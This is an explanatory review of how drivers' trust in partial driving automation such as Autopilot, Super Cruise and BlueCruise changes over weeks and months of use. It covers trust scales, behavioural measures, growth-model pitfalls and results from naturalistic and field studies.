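# How driver trust in partial automation changes over months of real-world use

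## What partial automation asks of the driver, and what trust means

Partial automation is driver assistance that controls a car's speed and steering at the same time, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Carmakers sell it under names such as Autopilot, Super Cruise and Pilot Assist. For most of a trip the driver has little to do, but may have to take over at short notice. How well people do this depends partly on how much they trust the system, and their trust changes as they use it. Someone who has owned such a car for six months has watched it handle a few hundred trips, and may also have felt it brake hard for no reason. Researchers disagree about how those months affect a driver's trust.

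Suppose a driver has a commute of about 35 minutes. The route starts on a residential street, passes a few traffic lights, follows a divided highway for about 24 minutes, goes through a construction zone with worn lane lines, and ends on city streets. The highway stretch is a realistic length for this technology because GM (2026) reports that customers who switch on Super Cruise, its hands-free system, average roughly 24 hands-free minutes per trip.

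### The levels of automation

The industry describes driving automation using the six levels in J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the education group PAVE, charts these levels. At Level 0, the car only warns the driver or helps for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does. Level 1 adds continuous help with either speed or steering. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, while lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Level 2, partial automation, runs both at once. At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the person must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a local driverless taxi, never needs a person to take over within its limits, and a Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere in any conditions.

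Responsibility for driving passes from the person to the system between Level 2 and Level 3. SAE says that a person using a Level 2 system is driving, even with feet off the pedals and no hand on the wheel, and must supervise constantly. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts this as "you drive, you monitor". The level therefore doesn't measure how much a car can do. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) makes turns and stops at lights, while Nissan's basic system follows a single lane. Yet TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* points out that the Tesla product is still Level 2 because a human has to supervise it.

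A driver merging onto the highway on her commute presses a button and picks a speed and a following gap. In a Nissan, according to the company, a front radar maintains the gap and a camera near the top of the windshield helps keep the car centered. When a truck pulls in ahead, the car slows, and when the road bends gently, the wheel turns by itself. The driver must still handle everything else, such as a mattress in the road or a car in the next lane that is about to cut in. She must also check the automation, which drivers of ordinary cars don't have to do. Volvo, in the owner's manual page *Pilot Assist*, makes drivers responsible for continuously assessing the system's performance. SAE Update (2022), SAE's magazine, describes both duties and adds that Level 2 systems typically work in free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, conditions that a construction zone does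 not meet.

Supervising partial automation takes decent eyesight and quick reactions, which some people who want the help no longer have. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla has promoted Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with a video of a 93-year-old owner. In the same article, Brian White, a trial lawyer who handles crash cases, objected that the older people who would gain most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one.

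### The systems on the road in late 2026

Many cars now have partial automation. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) reports 1.2 million cars worldwide with BlueCruise, and GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) gives a figure of nearly 750,000 for Super Cruise. All the systems in the table below require the driver to watch the road, but they differ in whether the driver must hold the wheel, where they work and how they monitor the driver.

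| System | Hands | Where it works | How the car checks on the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | On the wheel | Meant for controlled-access highways | Reminders to hold the wheel; cabin camera |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | No routine wheel check in recent versions | Any type of road | Cabin camera; a prompt to nudge the wheel if the camera cannot see the hands and arms |
| GM Super Cruise | May come off | Mapped divided highways and some mapped secondary roads | Camera that tracks head position and gaze |
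| Ford BlueCruise | May come off in mapped zones | 130,000 miles of controlled-access highway in the US and Canada | Camera that tracks head position and gaze |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | On the wheel; may come off in versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Single-lane driving; hands-off only on highways | Hand detection at the wheel; version 2.0 adds a camera |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | On the wheel | Roads where the camera can detect lane markings | Hands-off detection |

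Tesla's lineup has changed the most. Autopilot combines Tesla's cruise control with Autosteer, its lane centering. Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, according to Tesla's manual page *Autosteer*. Autopilot was included on every Tesla for nearly seven years. In January, Electrek (2026) reported that new cars would come with cruise control alone and that buyers would have to pay for automatic steering. The change covers the United States and Canada, according to TechSpot. Years of research on Autopilot owners therefore describe a product that is no longer standard on new Teslas there.

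Tesla's paid product is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), at $99 a month in the US. It follows a route from start to finish, and Tesla's manual page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, allows its use on residential and city streets. The driver could therefore supervise it for all 35 minutes of the commute, including the traffic lights and pedestrians, whereas in a Ford she supervises hands-free automation for the 24 highway minutes.

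GM and Ford limit hands-free driving to roads they have mapped in advance. GM maps them with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light beams, and Super Cruise compares the map with what the car's own sensors detect. In a Ford, the instrument display turns blue when the car enters a mapped zone and the driver may let go of the wheel. At the worn lane lines in the construction zone, Ford's BlueCruise is supposed to sound a warning and display the words "RESUME CONTROL". According to SlashGear's *Nissan's Hands-Free ProPilot Assist Is Good*, Nissan's basic system must detect hands on the wheel while it is active. Both GM and Ford plan to let drivers look away from the road on some highways starting in 2028.

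The systems also differ, less visibly, in how they respond when the driver steers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared four makes in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). Suppose the commuter edges away from a trailer riding the lane line. The Ford and Nissan systems stay on and let her choose her position in the lane. Tesla's Autopilot stops steering, and she has to switch it back on. Super Cruise also stops, but resumes by itself once she returns to the center and lets go, sometimes after a lag. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, thinks the bother of reactivating a system may make drivers less willing to step in.

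### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See at the University of Iowa, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions hold for a driver at 65 miles an hour, so trust in a car's automation is the driver's attitude that the system will do its job where failure would matter.

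Reliance is behavior, which here means switching the system on, leaving it on, and watching it less or more closely. Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. The commuter believes the car will hold its lane around the long bend because she has seen it do so every day since March. That belief gives her some trust in the system, and the trust leads her to intend to switch it on at the next on-ramp. She may still not do it. Lee and See mention people who trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or who find the effort greater than the benefit, and a driver going only one exit could easily be one of them. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance independently of trust.

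GM presents a billion hands-free miles as a sign of its customers' trust in Super Cruise. In Lee and See's terms, those miles measure reliance, not trust, and they do not show how closely drivers were watching the road. Scott Moura, a transportation researcher at UC Berkeley, told a reporter that he had used Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for about half of his driving over 16 months and kept his eyes on the road the entire time. Another owner could log the same miles while paying far less attention.

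Calibration is the match between a driver's trust and what the system can do. If trust is plotted against capability, good calibration is the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how precisely a driver's trust distinguishes levels of capability. A driver who trusts lane centering as much on worn markings as on fresh paint has poor resolution, even if her trust is about right on average. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions, so that she might trust the car to keep its distance from a truck but not to steer past one.

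Overtrust is hard for a driver to notice. Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver in San Francisco, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that he relies on Tesla's system about 95% of the time. He described a trip on which the car stopped for two pedestrians he had not seen. He took this as evidence of how good the system is, and it may have been, but he had also missed something he was supposed to catch while supervising it. Attentive drivers miss pedestrians too, so the episode does not show whether he trusts the system too much.

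The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would help. Lee and See give an example of each from outside driving. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected their automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them.

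According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often happen because designers ignore how rare the real event is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's commute calls for automatic hard braking once in 2,000 trips, and that the car brakes for a shadow only once in 100. She would still feel twenty false brakings for every real one. At 480 trips a year, that is about five false brakings a year and a real one about every four years, so she could easily give up on the system before it ever helped her.

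Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "automation abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function with little regard for the human operator, whose role becomes a by-product of the automation. That description fits the supervising driver of a Level 2 car uncomfortably well.

### The trust a driver brings and the trust she learns

A driver trusts a new car to some degree before she has any experience of it. *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), a review of 127 studies, separates trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to be vulnerable to automation. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, such as heavy rain or a bad night's sleep. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of the system, including experience of using it, and is the layer months of commuting can change most directly.

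A product's name can shape what people expect of it before they use it. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers about what the software could do. In October 2026, it dropped "Full Self-Driving" in Europe and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Germany's Transport Ministry had called the old name misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task.

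What drivers learn afterwards may be no better founded. In the owner's manual, Tesla warns drivers never to predict where Full Self-Driving (Supervised) will stop or continue through an intersection, because its behavior may appear inconsistent. It is hard to see how anyone could follow this warning, since a commuter who passes the same traffic lights 480 times a year will form expectations about what the car will do there. Those expectations are a large part of learned trust. The software also changes over the time she uses it. Ford has launched five generations of BlueCruise since 2021, and Tesla updates its cars wirelessly.

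### Three views of what months of use do

One view is that drivers pay less attention as they get used to the system, because each uneventful trip leads them to think watching is unnecessary. IIHS has pressed this concern the most. Another view is that drivers learn where the system is weak and stay attentive enough to take over when it matters. Some MIT researchers have argued this from recordings of Tesla owners, and it suits carmakers such as Ford, which writes that its customers drive safely and understand the technology. A third view, which builds on Parasuraman and Riley's point about false alarms, is that annoyance and disuse do more harm than over-trust. Researchers concerned with adoption share part of this worry, including Bryan Reimer of MIT, who warns that use of the technology may stall without trust.

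Much of the evidence comes from two organizations, the MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology (AVT) Consortium and IIHS. Reimer founded the consortium, which began work in 2015, and directs it with Bruce Mehler and Pnina Gershon. It studies how people use the driver assistance in cars already on sale, using data from real driving in different vehicles by drivers of different ages and levels of experience. It works with partners from the automotive, technology and insurance industries, according to MIT's *Building an understanding of how drivers interact with emerging vehicle technologies* (2024). IIHS, a nonprofit funded by car insurers, surveys owners, runs driving studies, and rates the safeguards that carmakers build into partial automation.

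Each has backers with a financial interest in the findings, since insurers pay for crashes and carmakers sell the systems. The two have also published together using the same recorded drives, so their agreement is not always independent confirmation.

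## How trust is measured over weeks and months of driving

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they ask drivers about it or infer it from what drivers do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews both approaches along with physiological signals, but studies of everyday driving mostly use questionnaires and recordings. Both methods have faults that matter more when researchers follow one driver for months than when they compare two cars in one afternoon.

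### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is a list of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Drivers rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the list was built. The researchers started with 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, and seven graduate students in linguistics or English judged which ones had to do with trust. After additions and cuts, 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust. Another group judged how similar pairs of words were, and the researchers wrote one statement for each cluster of similar words. "The system is reliable" came from a cluster that also contained "friendship" and "love".

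Some of the statements suit partial automation badly. Agreeing with "I am wary of the system" lowers a driver's trust score, but a driver supervising a Level 2 car should be a little wary. If she learns over three months that the car wanders where the lane lines are worn, and becomes warier there, her score falls even though her trust is better calibrated. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* raises the related objection that earlier surveys used generic items that weren't tailored to a system that needs constant supervision.

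The last statement, "I am familiar with the system", is a bigger problem for anyone studying change. Some of the students had judged familiarity unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept the word for continuity with older questionnaires. If a new owner marks it 1 in her first week and 7 in her third month, and answers everything else the same way both times, her average over the 12 items rises by half a point even though only her familiarity with the car has changed.

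Jian and colleagues called their scale a proposal and wanted someone to validate it by making a system perform worse and checking that ratings and reliance fell together. Part of that test came much later, in two experiments reported in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). In these, 540 people read descriptions of AI systems, including a self-driving car, and gave higher scores to the systems described as competent or fair. Their scores also predicted their stated willingness to use each system. Because the participants did no driving, the results are better evidence that the scale measures opinion than that it predicts behavior at the wheel.

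The same experiments pointed to two factors, trust and distrust, whereas Jian and colleagues had proposed a single dimension. *To trust or distrust AI* (2025) also reports two factors. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, suspect that the second factor may come from how people respond to negatively worded items. If distrust is separate, a single average score might not show that a driver has become more suspicious after a scare but no less confident.

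Körber's trust in automation scale, published in 2019, has 19 items and is based on a definition of trust as the user's willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions. The items include "The system reacts unpredictably", "I was able to understand why things happened" and "The developers are trustworthy". Because these items belong to separate subscales, a researcher can see whether a driver finds the car less predictable or only thinks less of its maker. Familiarity also has its own subscale, so researchers can keep it from inflating the trust score. However, the scale is long, and some items have little to do with driving. For example, a news story about the company could quickly change a driver's answer to "The developers take my well-being seriously".

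Expert reviewers have checked both scales against the same 13 criteria for sound questionnaire design. Körber's scale meets eight in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), and the Jian scale meets six in its own HRI Scale Database entry. The reviewers note that the original Jian paper has no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity. They also could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements, rather than the words they were based on.

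The third option is to ask a single question often. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) did this in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a US government study that lent cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. Drivers rated their trust in the speed control and in the steering separately, five times in all, so each driver gave ten answers instead of the 120 that the Jian scale would have required. Asking about each function separately also gives some idea of functional specificity.

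A single rating is less precise, though, and doesn't show why the driver chose that score. Walker and colleagues advise using one-item measures only when there is no alternative. A possible compromise is the three-item short form from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, which keeps the items on confidence, reliability and trust but drops those on wariness and familiarity.

Even weekly questions can be too far apart to catch a brief drop in trust. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked 40 people in a driving simulator with Level 3 automation to say aloud, eight times per drive, how much they currently trusted the system. Trust fell when the car swerved out of its lane, but had recovered by the end of the roughly 15-minute drive.

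### What drivers do

Recordings don't require interrupting anyone, but *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can make the same decision to rely on a system even if only one of them thinks it is trustworthy. Researchers commonly use half a dozen behaviors as proxies for trust, and each can change while trust stays the same.

The share of miles driven with the system on is the simplest measure to compute, but it depends on which miles count. Drivers in the US government study covered 216,585 miles and had automatic steering and speed control on together for about 32% of them. The share rises to 43% if we exclude the 53,360 miles driven below 40 mph with nothing switched on, most of which the drivers could not have automated. Even with a fixed definition, weather and routes affect the result. Russell and colleagues found that drivers were less likely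 to use the systems in rain, in heavy traffic and away from interstates, so a rainy month could look like a loss of trust. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* analysed 47 vehicles and found that most use was on motorways, so a commuter's share may change as soon as a new job changes her route. Heavy users surveyed for *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers* said they switched the system off mainly when they did not trust it, but also when driving was fun.

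Time with hands off the wheel depends heavily on what the car permits. A driver who moves from a Nissan that requires her hands on the wheel to a Ford that doesn't will let go far more often, whatever she thinks of either car. A software update that relaxes the wheel check could have the same effect in a car she already owns. Hands-off time is also hard to measure, because many cars detect steering input and can miss a hand resting lightly on the rim. In the government study, many warnings came when drivers already had their hands on the wheel. Video of the hands is therefore a better source than the car's signal.

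Video coders typically record the share of time a driver looks off the road and how often a glance away lasts longer than two seconds. Drivers tend to look around more on an empty highway than on a crowded one. A new user may also look down at the instrument display to check that the system is still on, which counts as a glance off the road but is part of supervising the system. Ebinger and colleagues reviewed earlier driving studies and found that trust and monitoring were correlated in several but not in others.

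How often drivers text or do other non-driving tasks varies with their day. A driver will answer a message from her child's school whether or not she trusts lane centering. The count also depends on how researchers sample the video. Russell and colleagues found more non-driving tasks than an earlier national study did, but they examined 15-second stretches of driving instead of 6-second ones, and a longer stretch is more likely to include a task such as reaching for a coffee. They also recruited only smartphone owners.

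The evidence that trust leads to such behavior is mixed. In the survey of heavy users, people who trusted the automation more reported doing more secondary tasks while it was on. In the government study, neither trust rating predicted whether a driver would misuse the system. The government study deserves more weight because it recorded drivers' behavior. The survey respondents reported both their trust and their behavior, and people who like the system may be more willing to admit to texting.

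The rate of warnings, per hour or per hundred miles, is easy to calculate from the car's data, but it depends on when the manufacturer chose to sound them. Four of the five models in the government study warned drivers when they detected no hands on the wheel, while the fifth did so when the car left its lane, so equal rates could reflect quite different behavior. Drivers also learn the timing, and one who has found that an occasional nudge of the wheel prevents warnings will get fewer in her third month than in her first, though she may be watching the road no more than before.

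The last proxy is the time the driver takes to switch the system back on after it has been turned off. A long delay might mean that she has lost confidence, but it might equally mean that traffic is heavy or her exit is a mile away. The delay also depends on the system's design, since Super Cruise resumes by itself after the driver steers and Autopilot does not. Practice shortens the delay for drivers who used to hunt for the button. Trips on which the driver never switches the system back on have no delay to record, but dropping them excludes the occasions when she may have been most reluctant to use it. It is better to treat each one as a delay of at least the time left in the trip.

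### Fitting a line to repeated ratings

Five ratings from one driver resemble each other because the same person gave them. Analysts who treated them as five independent opinions would overstate how much they knew. The usual remedy is a growth model, which has this form:

rating = intercept + slope × week + driver's own intercept + driver's own slope × week + error

The first two terms are the average driver's starting level of trust and its change per week. The next two adjust both values for each driver. The error term is whatever remains, such as the effect of a bad mood on the day the driver filled out the form.

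Suppose the average driver's trust score starts at 5 and rises by 0.1 points a week. Our commuter starts at 4, so her intercept differs from the average by −1. Her trust rises by 0.3 a week, so her slope differs by +0.2, and by week 4 she should be at about 5.2. Her neighbor starts at 6, loses 0.1 a week and is at 5.6 by week 4. Their two slopes average 0.1, even though her trust is rising and her neighbor's is falling.

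Russell and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, numbering the weeks from zero and adjusting for age group, gender and vehicle. They entered the week as a straight-line effect, which is common but can mislead. In a hypothetical study with weekly averages of 5.0, 4.0, 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0, trust drops by a full point in the first week and then climbs. The best-fitting straight line starts at 4.4 and rises by 0.35 every week, so a reader who sees only the slope would conclude that trust grew steadily from the start. The line also exaggerates the total gain, showing 1.4 points instead of 1.0. In the government study, average trust also dipped in the first week, although the fitted line rose. Plotting the weekly averages reveals such a dip, and an analyst can also fit a curve or estimate each week separately.

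### Who stays in the sample

Suppose eight drivers rate their trust at 6 and two rate it at 2, for an average of 5.2. The two skeptics then stop using the system and leave the study. The average is now 6.0, so trust appears to have risen by 0.8 points even though no driver's rating changed.

A growth model mostly avoids this problem because it compares each driver with her own earlier ratings, and the remaining eight show no change. But it can't detect changes in trust that were never recorded. If the two skeptics gave a 5, had a fright on the highway and quit before the next form, their last recorded rating would still be a 5.

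Loaned cars help keep drivers in a study. Only one participant in the government study left early, because the recording equipment failed, and the researchers recruited a replacement. A driver who stops using the automation in a loaned car can still fill in the weekly form, whereas someone who has let a Full Self-Driving subscription lapse is unlikely to appear in a survey of its users.

Ceiling effects bias results in the opposite direction by hiding real increases in trust. A driver who rates her trust 7 out of 7 on the first day cannot give a higher rating later, even if her trust grows. The average in the government study was already about 5.6 out of 7 at the start. The Jian scale may make this worse. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the scale is skewed toward positive ratings and that at least 100 reports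 had used it unaltered. When most people start near the top, a flat average is weak evidence that trust has stopped growing.

### Owners, borrowers and cameras

Owners chose their cars, and many paid extra for the automation, so they probably trusted it more than other drivers would even before first using it. Owners are still the right people to study to learn how owners behave, but their trust ratings may not apply to people whose employers give them a car with the same system.

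Borrowers are more typical in that respect but unusual in others. The government study recruited drivers aged 25 to 54 from the Washington, DC, area who drove at least 60 miles each weekday and had records clean enough to meet the university's requirements. It paid them 25 cents a mile up to 1,200 miles and a flat $440 if they drove farther, so passing 1,200 miles raised the total payment from $300 to $440. The cars also came with free access to toll lanes, where traffic was more likely to move fast enough for the automation to work. Payment did not depend on using the automation, but people may well have driven more highway miles than usual. Borrowers also know they will return the car in four weeks, which gives them less reason to master a system they find irritating.

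The cameras in those cars covered the driver's face, hands, lap and feet, and a microphone recorded continuously. People may behave well for the first few days and then forget about the equipment. If they do, phone use and glances away from the road will rise over the following weeks, as they would if drivers were becoming complacent about the automation. Comparing driving with and without the system under the same cameras helps separate the two explanations, provided the two kinds of driving are otherwise alike.

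### How long the studies last

Studies described as long-term typically last between four and twelve weeks. The government study lasted four weeks for each driver. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), working with the University of Utah, tracked drivers of Level 2 cars for several weeks as they grew familiar with the systems. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and others in which 15 people new to ACC drove a set route ten times over two months. Their trust, measured with the Jian scale, leveled off after the fifth drive.

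That leveling may partly reflect the route. Walker and colleagues argue that experience should be counted in distinct situations rather than hours or miles, because a driver who has followed the same wide curve a hundred times has learned about only that curve. By that standard, a fixed route may present no new situations after the fifth drive. Our commuter also drives a single route, although over a year she'll meet snow, roadworks and probably a software update.

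Surveys can reach people who have owned a car for years. But a one-time survey compares new owners with different people who have had the car longer, and those who disliked it may have sold it. Researchers need to follow the same drivers to tell whether their trust changed or the groups surveyed were different to begin with.

Rare events are the other reason to want longer studies. Suppose again that a car brakes for nothing once in 100 trips. The commuter makes 40 trips in four weeks, so her chance of experiencing no false braking in that time is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67%. Over six months and 240 trips, it is about 9%. Most people in a four-week study of such cars would not have experienced false braking, so the study would be a poor test of the view that annoyance and disuse matter most. It would also be poor at detecting inattention that takes half a year to develop.

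## How drivers' reported trust changes with experience

After a few weeks with partial automation, drivers on average trust it somewhat more than they did at first, and they trust the speed control more than the steering. These findings are compatible with all three views, which differ on how the added trust affects drivers' attention and their use of the system. Trust ratings show when trust changes and by how much, but they aren't enough on their own to determine which view is right.

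### Before and after the first drive

People have opinions about these systems before they ever use one. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, questioned 106 employees of the Dutch road authority who had never driven or ridden in a Level 2 car. The employees rated, from 1 to 5, how far they trusted such a car to cope with each of 12 situations without their taking over. They then drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, trying two cars from Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo. They answered the same questions right after the drive and again two weeks later. Their trust changed significantly after the drive in seven of the situations:

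| Situation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance in average highway traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Curve on the highway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Driver's lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Deer crosses the highway | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |

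Average trust across all 12 situations fell only slightly, from 3.29 to 3.10, but the gap between the most and least trusted situations widened from 2.2 points to 2.8. A researcher who asked only about trust in general might have missed this wider gap. In Lee and See's terms, the drivers' trust had gained resolution. They had initially overestimated the cars in several situations and underestimated them in the two that the cars handled well.

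Trust fell most for curves, where most of the drivers had felt the car stray from its lane. It also fell for the deer, although no deer had appeared, and this was a correct adjustment because none of the cars could detect animals. Walker and colleagues take this as a sign that experience helps people judge situations they haven't met. It may also reflect what the drivers were told, because each session opened with a presentation on partial automation and an expert rode in the front passenger seat explaining the system. The lower rating for night driving is harder to count as an improvement. Nobody had driven in the dark, and the researchers offer no evidence that the cars handled it badly, so the drivers may have become more cautious in general.

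A first drive can also raise trust sharply. In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) put 30 people in a Mercedes with Level 3 automation on a German highway, and their average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a 7-point scale in one session. This result isn't directly comparable with Level 2, because the Mercedes system watches the road itself. It also works only at up to 60 km/h, in good conditions and behind another vehicle, so drivers have fewer chances to be disappointed by it. The drivers first rated their trust after a two-minute video, before using the system. Studies that take the first rating after a test drive miss any change in trust during that drive.

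### The first month

In the government study by Russell and colleagues, a researcher met each of the 120 drivers at home or work for about an hour and a half. The researcher demonstrated the automation on the road and named conditions in which it might fail, including heavy rain, glare, curves and faded lane markings. The driver then drove with the system until comfortable with it, and only then gave a first trust rating. About three in ten drivers had previously driven a car with some form of automated speed or steering control.

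The drivers rated their trust again by phone after each of the first three weeks, and in person when they returned the car at the end of the fourth. These are the averages on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Function | After test drive | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Return of car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed control | 5.59 | 5.45 | 5.79 | 6.03 | 5.92 |
| Steering | 5.59 | 5.36 | 5.69 | 5.88 | 5.67 |

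Trust in both functions dipped in the first week, rose for two weeks, then fell again at the end. The first-week dip was small, at 0.14 points for speed control and 0.23 for steering, and the researchers did not test it separately. Each average has a standard error of about 0.12, so the dip for speed control could be due to chance, while the dip for steering seems slightly more reliable.

The drivers' complaints may explain the dip. The most common complaint about speed control (83 comments) was that the car braked hard when it came up on slower traffic. Drivers had expected it to start braking sooner. The most common complaint about steering (72 comments) was about the car's position in the lane. Drivers expected it to keep to the center, which most of the five models could not do. Russell and colleagues think people came away from the demonstration still expecting too much. They do not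 break the comments down by week, so the link to the first-week dip is an inference, but an early dip is what we would expect if drivers found these faults during their first few commutes.

Some drivers deliberately tested the system's limits. In the first week, four ignored a warning to put their hands back on the wheel, to see what the car would do. They kept their eyes on the road, and most held their hands near the wheel. Drivers who ran tests like these were often explaining the system to a passenger.

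After the first week, trust in the speed control recovered and rose above its starting level. Russell and colleagues attribute this to drivers learning its limitations and using it more effectively. Our commuter, for example, might learn that the car brakes late for the queue at her exit and start slowing down a little earlier herself, so the car surprises her less even though it works no better than it did in week 1.

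The fall at the end is harder to explain. It may reflect the switch from phone calls to a meeting in person, since people may answer differently face to face. But the first rating was also taken in person, so if people simply gave higher ratings by phone, reported trust should have risen in week 1, and it dipped instead. A constant effect of the change in method could explain either the dip or the late fall, but not both.

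### How large the rise was

Using the kind of growth model described in the previous section, Russell and colleagues estimated that trust in the speed control rose by 0.14 points a week and trust in the steering by 0.07. Over four weeks, gains at those rates would total 0.56 and 0.28 points, but the raw averages rose by only 0.33 and 0.08.

The straight line exaggerates the gain because trust dipped early and fell back at the end. With five equally spaced ratings, an ordinary best-fit line through the averages has this slope:

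slope = [2 × (last − first) + (fourth − second)] ÷ 10

For steering, drivers' last trust rating was 0.08 above their first, and their fourth was 0.52 above their second. These differences give a slope of (2 × 0.08 + 0.52) ÷ 10, or about 0.07, which matches the published figure even though the full model is more complicated. Roughly three quarters of that slope comes from the rise between weeks 1 and 3, which was mostly a recovery from the dip. The 0.08 difference is therefore a better measure of how much more drivers trusted the steering after a month.

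The researchers themselves describe the steering result in two ways. They report a statistically significant increase, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0009 to 0.14 points a week, and in their summary they write that there was "no real change". The second description is the more useful one. (A summary table near the end of their report also swaps the two final scores, giving steering the 5.92 that belongs to speed control.)

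Drivers initially trusted the speed control and the steering equally, then came to prefer the speed control. Several other studies found the same preference. In a side study by Russell and colleagues, 48 people made one round trip of about 250 miles in a Tesla and rated the speed control 6.6 and the steering 5.7. *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure* (IIHS, 2020) reports that volunteers trusted adaptive cruise control (ACC) more than lane centering in four of the five vehicles they tried. *Which partially automated driving function do drivers prefer?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and colleagues, 2024) describes two field studies on public highways with 132 drivers in all. Trust generally rose over time in both. In the first study, drivers trusted ACC more than the lane-keeping function, even though they reported more trouble operating ACC. In the second, they trusted an automatic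 lane-change function least.

This is good evidence of functional specificity, and it suggests that drivers can find a control awkward without thinking the function behind it is unreliable. A single rating of "the automation" therefore combines two opinions that may be diverging.

### What drivers did as their trust changed

Russell and colleagues reviewed short samples of video and found what they called improper use in 247 of the 1,295 samples with speed control and steering both on, or about 19%. Neither a driver's trust nor the week of the study predicted improper use. If greater trust made people careless, improper use should have grown over the four weeks or been worse among the most trusting drivers.

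That result is weaker than it sounds because of what counted as improper use. In 140 of the samples, the driver was using the system on a road it wasn't meant for, and in 81 it was raining. Only 45 showed a driver with both hands off the wheel. (Some samples showed two problems.) A person can use lane centering in the rain while watching the road closely. So the finding shows that trust did not predict where and when people used the system improperly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether trust affected their attention.

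The count of non-driving tasks comes closer to measuring attention, but it is still a loose measure because it includes talking to a passenger and checking the instrument panel. Drivers were doing something besides driving less often with both functions on (about 60% of samples) than with neither on (66%). The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0506) and did not change from week to week. During non-driving tasks, drivers looked away from the road 13.2% of the time with both functions on and 11.7% with neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

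By the end of the month, drivers agreed fairly strongly (5.6 out of 7) that the automated steering worked well enough for them to do other things while it was on. Yet on camera they did no more of this than when they steered themselves, so they relied on the system less than their reported trust would suggest.

The drivers had five crashes, all minor, and 66 near-crashes. Above 40 mph, the combined rate per 1,000 miles was 0.18 with both functions on (13 events) and 0.16 with neither (7 events), and the difference was not significant (p = 0.68). A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% range for the ratio of the two rates from less than half to nearly three. The study therefore can't rule out that automation made these events much more or much less common.

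Russell and colleagues acknowledge that screening out people with poor driving records may have reduced risky behavior, and that four weeks is a short time. Their findings are consistent with drivers adapting and staying vigilant, but also with inattention that takes longer than four weeks to develop.

### Novices over six to eight weeks

The University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2023), ran somewhat longer and used people with no experience of such systems. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues lent cars to 30 commuters for six to eight weeks, filmed them, tested them on the road and surveyed their opinions four times. The drivers' average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.25 to 3.45, then 3.50, then 3.75. The surveys were two weeks apart, so they could have missed a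 temporary drop in the first week.

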